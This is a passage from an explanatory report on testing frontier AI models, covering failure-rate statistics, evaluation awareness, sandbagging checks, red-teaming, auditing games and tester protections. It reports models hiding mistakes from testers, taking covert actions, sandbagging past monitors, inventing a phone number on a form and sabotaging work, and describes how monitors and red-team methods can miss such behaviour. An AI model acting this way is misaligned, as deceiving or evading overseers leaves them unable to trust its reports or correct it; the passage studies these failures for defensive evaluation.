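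After 3,000 runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers use the assistant a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure. At $10 each, those runs would cost $30 million.

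If the monitor catches only half of the failures, a clean result supports a weaker limit, about 6/n instead of 3/n. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose the assistant misuses every password it finds, but only one task in 10,000 contains a password. Testers who sample 3,000 ordinary tasks would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

They could find this failure almost immediately by planting passwords in ten tasks. A built scenario can reveal a rare failure in only a few tests, provided that somebody has thought of what triggers it. The developer can then use records of real work to estimate how often customers' files contain passwords, and multiply that by how often the model fails when they do. For triggers that nobody has thought of, the developer has to rely on the sample. OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed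 failures in Astra does not establish that the model is reliable.

Averages can also mislead because failures may come in clusters. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages. If agents influence one another, a developer could see no failures for months and then hundreds in a weekend.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, and that its true rate of misbehaviour is r. The testers will then see a rate of

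(1 − a) × r

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run made public in September 2025, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model misbehaved 10% of the time, but never when it recognised a test, the same rise in awareness would lower its observed rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9% without any change in how it behaves in real use. Counting remarks probably understates awareness, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

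OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written anti-scheming rules before acting. The researchers measured how often the models took *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the lower rates harder to interpret.

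Under the formula, if o3 recognised none of the tests before the training, it would have to recognise about 97% of them afterwards for awareness alone to account for the fall. That seems unlikely, but awareness could account for part of it.

Later work suggests that tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", or thinking about how they are being tested or overseen. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be because a model that believes the testers want to see whether it can finish a difficult task will ignore a warning it would obey at a customer's company. Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they overstated how often the models ignored warnings.

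Training may be making this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts it rates highly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo, in joint work with OpenAI, found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as this training continues. Such a model would benefit from identifying who is grading it and what they want.

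Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *More realistic tests.* Testers remove the clues that give a test away, such as placeholder names and obstacles that are too convenient. OpenAI finds that a later model may easily spot an environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one, so testers have to keep rebuilding them.
- *Data from real use.* A task taken from a real conversation contains fewer artificial clues. But when another model imitates the user's tools, an inconsistent response can still reveal the simulation. Live use avoids this problem, but the first serious failure may then harm somebody.
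- *White-box methods*, which examine the inside of the model. Researchers can train a probe on activations from tests and from real work, then use it to estimate how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. They can also weaken the pattern the probe has found and see whether the model behaves worse. A change in behaviour suggests that awareness was affecting the result, although weakening the pattern may disturb other things the model does.
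- *Earlier checkpoints.* Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", which examine intermediate versions of the model, its training tasks and the rewards it received. If the model became good at recognising tests late in training, an earlier version may show its tendencies more openly. That version is also a different model, so its behaviour may not match that of the one on sale.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

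Evaluation awareness can also affect capability tests, because a model that recognises a test could sandbag. Testers can check for this by changing what the model believes is at stake. For example, they might give it 200 security questions without mentioning any consequences, then 200 similar questions with a note that a high score will lead the developer to restrict it. If the model scores 60% on the first set and 45% on the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal scores are less informative, since a model that distrusts every test might underperform on both sets.

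Testers can also check for hidden skills by training a copy of the model on a few correct answers and then testing it on different questions. A sudden large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill, because it could hardly have learned it from so few examples. With more examples, testers can no longer tell whether the model already had the skill or learned it during the added training.

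Testers can also have a model underperform on purpose, or sandbag, and see whether their monitors notice. Futurum Group reports that in adversarial testing, Astra could sandbag strategically in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch this. This does not show that Astra held back in its ordinary tests. But if a monitor finds no sandbagging, that is only weak evidence that a model was doing its best.

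### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has proposed a way to combine these kinds of evidence. It concentrates on *subversion*, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

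1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model.
4. Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the evaluator's job is to verify or disprove each claim. To test the first claim, the evaluator could look for training tasks that rewarded a model for hiding mistakes. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions during training for future versions on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. An evaluator who found such instructions would want to check whether training had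 rewarded the model for writing them.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Finding no subversion in a million internal sessions means little if the monitor cannot recognise subversion. An evaluator could test the monitor by inserting 100 examples of subversive reasoning into the records and counting how many it flags. The examples would have to resemble what a capable model would write, and nobody can be sure that they do. The word "never" also makes the third claim hard to prove. If the evaluator checks only a sample of sessions, the rule of three applies, and even a clean sample cannot prove the claim.

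This design requires more of a developer than an earlier one that Apollo staff helped write. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer could argue that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. One option was to show that the model lacked the ability to do so. That argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so the developer has to rely more on evidence about what the model tends to do and whether anyone would notice.

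Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that testing should start well before release, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company months before anyone tests the final version, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo is piloting the design at OpenAI.

### METR's assessments of alignment and monitoring

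METR's planned alignment assessment for OpenAI is broader. It will look for misbehaviour of any kind in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that METR will be able to sample checkpoints, the monitors' reports, and records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits and work in cycles. For example, if it found a few cases of the model using other people's passwords, it could build experiments to make the behaviour more frequent, test several checkpoints to find when it began, then search the records again for related cases.

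A model that uses a stray password to finish a job sooner is not trying to undermine its developer, so Apollo's four claims could all be true of it. METR could still count the use of the password as a failure. Apollo's design, however, makes a negative result easier to interpret, because the evaluator states in advance what would disprove each claim. If METR finds nothing, readers will need to know how many records it examined, how it chose them and how likely its methods were to catch a failure.

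That last question is partly about monitoring, which METR plans to assess separately. In October 2026 it published a proposal for a control assessment, which would examine whether the measures around a model would catch or stop it if it misbehaved. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to one focused on its monitors, which METR stress-tested in an earlier exercise. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to establish, among other things, whether the agent would have gone further. Researchers could test this by rerunning the events under different conditions.

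## What a search for flaws can show that a fixed benchmark cannot

Testers can plant passwords in a coding assistant's files and find out within a few runs whether it misuses them, but only if somebody has thought to test for this. Red-teaming is a way to find flaws that nobody has thought of yet. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for groups that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*).

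### The case for a searching attitude

In a 2023 paper on external scrutiny, Anderljung and colleagues argued that only a more exploratory approach can make up for several weaknesses of fixed tests.

Tests lag behind risks because somebody has to notice a new ability before anyone can write a test for it. In 2023, benchmarks for many risks, such as help with biological weapons, were still in development, though researchers have built more since. Microsoft's red team, which has tested over 100 AI products, often works on harms that no benchmark covers yet, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. For example, when new models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots, the team had to work out for itself how people might misuse them.

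Tests also go out of date as models improve. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts with internet access scored, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

People can game a fixed test. Anderljung and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. An AI developer can get a misleading score without intending to deceive anyone. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train a model to do well on any task that can be defined precisely enough for a benchmark. For instance, a model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice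 medical questions but be less helpful to doctors, who need to know when it is unsure. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is more like the Volkswagen cars.

Fixed tests may fail to reproduce real conditions, and they cover only the risks their designers knew about. A benchmark of short programming tasks will not show what a coding assistant does on the third day of a job, when two managers have given it contradictory instructions.

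Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to try to "break" and "stretch" models. Breaking a model means getting it to do something undesirable, such as using a password it has no permission to use. Stretching it means finding the most it can do, perhaps by giving it better tools and a larger network to attack than any in the benchmark. They think of these evaluators more as scientists than as auditors. An auditor needs an existing best practice to compare a system with, while a scientist tries to discover something new.

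Gaming is a problem for searches too, though a smaller one. A developer that knows a red team's favourite methods can train its model against them, and a model may recognise that a red-teamer is testing it as easily as it recognises a benchmark. But red-teamers can change their methods when this happens, whereas changing a fixed benchmark makes it a different test.

### Average case and worst case

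Let L(x) be 1 if the assistant fails on input x and 0 if it does not. A benchmark with n items gives an average:

[L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(xₙ)] / n

In a search for flaws, testers look for the maximum of L(x) over all the inputs people could give the model. A single failure proves that the maximum is 1. To prove that it is 0, testers would have to try every possible input, and a language model has far too many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources.

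A model's average score on a benchmark can improve while its worst failures become more serious. For example, an update might reduce an AI assistant's ordinary mistakes from 5% of tasks to 1%, but also make it delete a customer's files when it receives a rare combination of instructions.

Suppose one ordinary input in 100,000 triggers a flaw. A benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has a 99% chance of missing it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance of catching it, the benchmark would need about 300,000 inputs.

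A red-teamer might notice that the assistant gives slightly muddled answers when two instructions conflict. The red-teamer writes more inputs like these, keeps the ones that make the answers stranger, and eventually reaches a kind of input that triggers the flaw one time in 50. From there, the chance of finding it within 150 tries is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This leaves out the work of getting that far. It also assumes that the flaw gives some sign before it appears in full. If the assistant behaves normally on everything except the exact trigger, the red-teamer has no clues to follow and, as with the benchmark, can find the flaw only by chance.

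### How often a known flaw appears

The rate of one in 50 applies only to the red-teamer's inputs. As with the planted passwords, the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often customers send inputs of the same kind. If one ordinary input in 2,000 is of this kind, and no other kind triggers the flaw, the flaw affects one input in 100,000, or ten a day at a million tasks a day. If only one in two million is of this kind, there is one failure about every 100 days. The red-teamer's last 150 tries would give the same results in both cases.

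Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a harmful response may not show why the model produced it or what else might produce something similar. People may also disagree about whether the response was harmful.

How often a flaw appears in ordinary use matters most for accidents, so the developer needs to estimate that rate for customers who mean no harm. An attacker can search for the flaw deliberately, so the effort needed to find it is a better guide to the danger of an attack than how often customers encounter it.

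OpenAI's deployment simulation aims to predict how often a new model will fail in real use by having it continue past conversations. OpenAI tried it on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use, so they could not adjust them afterwards. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* presents the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it works less well for rare failures.

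Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate rare risks from smaller samples. A model can give different answers to the same query, so they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer shows the bad behaviour. A query that has so far produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They take the ten riskiest queries in a test set and fit the line

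log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is a query's elicitation probability, 1/n is the share of queries at least that risky, and a and b are constants. Extending the line gives a forecast of p for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but a forecast of ten failures a day could mean anywhere from one to 100. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send after release, which would not be true of an attacker who keeps adapting.

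Eshra and colleagues search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and estimate how probable that behaviour is. Their software generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, makes variations on them and repeats the process, recording the share kept at each stage. If it keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They tested 12 models for extremely long answers, and some also for endless repetition, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate a probability. But the random prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another language model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are suitable for comparing models under controlled conditions but do not estimate how often customers would see the behaviour.

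*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single query, but somebody has to find that query first. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and correct mathematically for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

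### What fixed benchmarks do better

Suppose the old version of the assistant passes 900 of 1,000 benchmark tasks and the new one passes 930. If the two were equally reliable, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Now suppose one red team finds three flaws in the old version and another finds five in the new one. The new version may be worse, or the second team may have been more skilful or had more time.

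A benchmark is also easy to repeat. Another laboratory can run the same tasks to check the score, and the developer can rerun them after every update to check that an old problem has not returned. Once the benchmark is built, each run usually costs much less than weeks of expert work.

Fixed rules also limit how much testers can influence the result. A red-teamer who wants a product to launch on time can stop early or dismiss a worrying transcript as unrealistic. Benchmark designers make most of these judgements before anyone sees the results, when they choose the tasks and the scoring rule. They may choose badly, but if the benchmark is public, anyone can inspect their choices.

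Even critics of benchmarks see value in sharing them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind decades of progress in AI.

### Criticisms of red-teaming

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises by AI companies and others, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, what it should cover or how to judge its success. Some exercises concentrated on national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

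In exercises that recruited members of the public to search for flaws, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder problems may have gone untested. A company could truthfully report thousands of attacks even if most of them were similar.

The main aim of red-teaming seems to be *coverage*, a view of all the ways a system might cause harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) sets out the criticism that in-house teams fall short of this because their members are too similar, know too much about the system or rely on the developer's own categories of harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that current work focuses on technical weaknesses in models, although red-teaming began as a broader exercise in thinking critically about whether a plan would work.

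Results from different exercises are also hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model can all change what a red team finds.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that testers achieve. In one study they reviewed, a method of getting past a model's refusals had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival. But the researchers had collected 392 answers to each request with the first method and judged the most promising one, while they had judged the rival on a single answer. A method that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

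Grading errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of the attacks, and an automatic judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Some supposedly harmful test requests are also not harmful. In another study, they checked ten requests meant to test OpenAI's ban on political uses and found that only one clearly broke the policy.

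These problems undermine claims that one model is safer than another, but they matter much less when the claim is only that a particular flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof" and say it can produce valuable examples without measuring anything. If a red-teamer has a transcript of the assistant breaking into an unrelated system, and others can confirm it, the developer has a flaw to fix whatever the success rate.

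Feffer and colleagues also found that in all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is good evidence that a search can find flaws those methods miss, but it probably overstates how often that happens. They found the exercises through public reports and news stories, and a company has less reason to publicise an exercise that found nothing.

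None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. Test results have had more influence since then, as when OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Public red-teaming is one response to the criticism about coverage. Outsiders with different jobs, languages and experiences may notice harms that the developer's staff would miss. But if every participant has half an hour and looks for the easiest failure, a larger crowd will mostly find the same flaws. The benefit depends on how the organisers divide and reward the work. It also helps to publish which risks nobody tested, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, so that readers do not mistake a long list of attacks for full coverage.

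### Open-world evaluations

In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues, who include researchers at Princeton University and AISI, described a form of testing that falls between a benchmark and an open-ended search. In an *open-world evaluation*, an AI agent attempts a long, realistic task, and people study closely how it goes about it. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- *Openness*: the agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a sealed test environment.
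- *Complexity and duration*: the task has many connected steps and would take a person days or weeks.
- *Number of tasks*: there is only one task, or a few, so that people can examine each in detail.
- *Human intervention*: people may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- *Method of evaluation*: the findings come mainly from reading the agent's logs, with less reliance on a single score.

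An evaluation can qualify without meeting all five. The evaluators set the task in advance, as with a benchmark, but they try to find the most an agent can do, and they check the logs for anything unexpected.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming, including security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and a harness called OpenClaw. The researchers first did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

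The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were needed because of Apple's rules, a software crash or the researchers' requirement that they approve the release. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

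More worryingly, the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have counted this as a complete success. The researchers had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which they think may have encouraged it to invent the number.

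The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had visible formatting errors, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality. The result was still a useful warning that agents might soon be able to flood the store with apps, and the researchers told Apple about it four weeks before publishing.

One success shows that the agent can do the task, but gives little evidence of how reliably it can do so. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The test also did not show how the agent would deal with a rejection, since Apple raised no substantive objections. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to reproduce and cannot cleanly rank models, partly because the internet changes between runs. A later agent might find a description of this test online. Kapoor and colleagues intend open-world evaluations to complement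 benchmarks, which remain better for comparing models.

### Turning a found flaw into a benchmark item

An evaluator could use the invented phone number to build a fixed test of whether other agents make things up. The evaluator would first repeat the original situation, perhaps 50 times, to see how often the agent invents a number. Microsoft's red team similarly tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people in ordinary jobs without giving their gender, running each prompt 50 times and recording the gender of the people in the pictures.

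The evaluator then changes one detail at a time to find out what matters. The agent may invent a phone number but not a tax number, or it may invent answers only when told not to ask for help. The evaluator uses these findings to write 200 forms with different pieces of information missing, and some with nothing missing, to catch agents that ask for help unnecessarily. A scoring rule distinguishes between asking, leaving the field blank and inventing an answer. Every model can now take the same test. AISI did something similar when it recreated its agents' attack on an open-source project as a simulation and compared three models.

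The new test measures only how often models invent information on these forms, and it may leave out what caused the problem. The original agent invented the number during a long job, while under pressure to avoid asking for help. If that pressure was the cause, an agent might complete 200 short forms honestly and still make something up in real work.

Choosing test items because they made a model fail also introduces a bias. Suppose a red-teamer tries 1,000 prompts, each with a 2% chance of failure, and saves the 20 or so that fail. A new model with the same 2% failure rate would probably pass all 20, and the problem would seem to be fixed. Testers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model on the saved prompts and comparing the new model with that second result.

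Once the items are public, developers can train on them. A model might learn to leave the phone number blank on these forms and still invent tax numbers on others. One of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied ended with the release of 38,961 attacks for testing other models. The collection saves other testers a lot of work, but a good score on it may show only that a developer has dealt with those attacks. Keeping some items private and writing new variations helps show whether the improvement extends beyond the published items.

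Adding tests for newly found flaws to a benchmark also makes scores from different years hard to compare, unless testers run the old models again. A developer can keep one set of tests unchanged to follow the trend and put tests for new flaws in another.

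## Running a search for flaws and knowing when to stop

A search for flaws has no fixed list of tasks, but following a procedure helps testers avoid common mistakes and lets others see what they did.

### From an objective to a suspicion

The developer states the objective and leaves the method to the testers. For the coding assistant, the objective might be to find ways it misleads customers about its work. Testers drift towards whatever failure is easiest to produce if the objective is too vague, and most of their findings will resemble the examples if it comes with too many.

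*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human and AI red-teamers. Instructions for people tend to be long and specific to a field, while instructions for AI agents mostly target harm in general and less often define the expertise needed. If a developer briefs people and agents this differently and their findings differ, it can't tell whether the testers or the instructions caused the difference.

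Next, the developer chooses testers with different expertise. A programmer might notice bad code, while an accountant might notice that the assistant rounded a tax figure to make a test pass. If the testers are too similar, their separate lists of findings will be nearly identical.

The testers then *explore widely*, running short trials on many kinds of work. The usual mistake is to seize on the first promising idea, which shows in the records when most attempts concern one hypothesis. The testers also *log every hypothesis and failed attempt*. If a log contains only successes, nobody can tell which of the other areas were examined and found sound and which were never examined.

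Some flaws first appear as weak signs. Suppose an AI assistant starts a set of tests that normally takes a minute, then reports two seconds later that they all passed. Testers who want a dramatic transcript may ignore this. Their mistake may come to light only months later, when a customer complains and somebody finds the same clue in the old logs.

### From a suspicion to a fix

The testers try to *reproduce* the false report and *reduce* it to the simplest situation that still causes it. They might find that when the testing program is missing and the customer says the job is urgent, the assistant claims to have run the tests 8 times out of 20, but never in 20 attempts when the customer mentions no deadline. One common error is giving up too early, since a flaw that appears in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs. Another is simplifying so far that the testers study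 a different flaw, and a fix then works on the simplified version but not on the original.

Testers rate a flaw's severity by considering how much harm it could do, how often customers would encounter it and whether existing safeguards would catch it. Two people should rate each flaw separately, since a large disagreement means the scale is unclear. If many ratings fall just below the level that would delay a launch, somebody outside the product team should check them.

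They *report* the flaw to someone with the authority to act, and limit who sees details that would help an attacker. A report can lead to a repair without changing anyone's view of the wider risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chip company Nvidia 10% for how its framework uses red-teaming results, because the framework considers only risks specified in advance. The reviewers recommend that a newly discovered risk should lead to new risk modelling in the other areas it affects.

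After the fix, someone who did not write it retests the assistant on the original case, on variations of that case and on ordinary work. If the assistant passes the original case but fails the variations, the flaw is still there. If the assistant now refuses to run tests at all, the fix has caused a new problem.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Testers can follow every step and still miss a flaw. One way to test their skill is an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this as a way to check audits.

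Researchers trained a model to have, and conceal, an objective connected with *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the task was meant to encourage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model messages and read its replies did not.

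Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies the keys to winning as interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's activations, and a program that searches the training data by meaning. Both need information that an ordinary customer doesn't have.

Four teams are too few to measure the value of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team may have been less skilled or less lucky. A later auditing game on sandbagging also suggests that access matters, since the auditors could not identify the underperforming models from the outside.

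The game is less informative about flaws that arise naturally. Its auditors were looking for a planted flaw, but a real audit may have nothing to find, so a game with only a flawed model does not measure false alarms. Deliberate training may also leave clearer traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more diffuse. A search of the training data might also turn up examples written to create a planted flaw, which would not exist for an accidental one. The same people also can't play twice, because they know the answer after the first game.

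### Human and automated searchers

AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like. Working alone, Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Just four fully independent searches, each with a 13% chance, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. The many pooled agents may have done no better than this because they shared blind spots or because correct answers got lost among wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so their results on it may be too favourable.

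AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied inputs for the target, it succeeded in 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

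In AuditBench, tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tools that do not. This seems to conflict with the results of the auditing game, but the agents often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The tools also differed in which flaws they helped to find. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program that uses AI agents to test a model in many invented scenarios. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri's results, it detected a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it detected an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned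 the target about a third as often as agents that didn't, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from them. A developer that relies on one automated tool may therefore miss flaws that a simpler search would have caught.

People can find some of what agents miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with five models. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data or damaging code. The other two were harmless controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher with access to these transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

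Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall summaries and average scores because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The human researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide from auditors, so a more careful one might have escaped both the automated auditor and the researcher.

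Computer security offers larger comparisons, although they involve finding weaknesses in ordinary systems or completing set challenges. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an AI agent called ARTEMIS and ten professionals looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and did better than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But 18% of ARTEMIS's submissions were invalid. AI agents generally produced more false alarms than people and struggled with graphical interfaces, and most of the other agents in the study did worse than most of the professionals.

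*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled, so automation may not account for the whole difference. A challenge also has a known goal, so attackers don't have to decide what to look for, which is the hardest part of an open search.

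### Rewards for finding flaws

Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several independent teams compete in an "adversarial audit", with extra pay for those that expose flaws, to give testers a reason to look hard. But competition also gives teams a reason to withhold weak signs of a flaw, even when another team could make better use of them. A neutral organiser could collect every team's logs and share them after the contest.

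Rival developers can also act as independent testers. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Anthropic said OpenAI's results helped it learn about the limitations of its own models.

Public contests bring in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with cash prizes, whose organisers added successful attacks to shared benchmarks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest, sponsored by AISI and frontier developers, in which 464 people submitted 67,634 attacks against 13 models and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants would not favour particular companies. They removed exact copies of attacks, but slightly different versions of one idea could still count separately.

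A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. If every report earns the same amount, people will look for easy flaws and split one flaw into several reports. Paying more for severe or unfamiliar flaws makes this less common. A bounty also pays nothing to someone who searches carefully and finds nothing, so a developer that wants thorough coverage should pay some testers for their time and add a bonus for what they find.

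### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to make a model misbehave may be breaking the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms, or suspended people who reported flaws. According to Stanford HAI, researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection, including voluntary company policies, established ways to disclose flaws and safeguards from the US Justice Department.

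In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise by a developer not to penalise people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. Developers would promise not to sue over research, even if it exposed the company to criticism. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

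In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, a text that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith tests. It is based on one HackerOne introduced for ordinary software in 2022. A company that adopts such a text can make promises only about its own actions. If an AI agent damages somebody else's computer during a test, the computer's owner isn't bound by those promises. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also want policymakers to protect good-faith testers, since fear of liability could push testers towards safe, checklist-style work.

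### Estimating how many flaws remain

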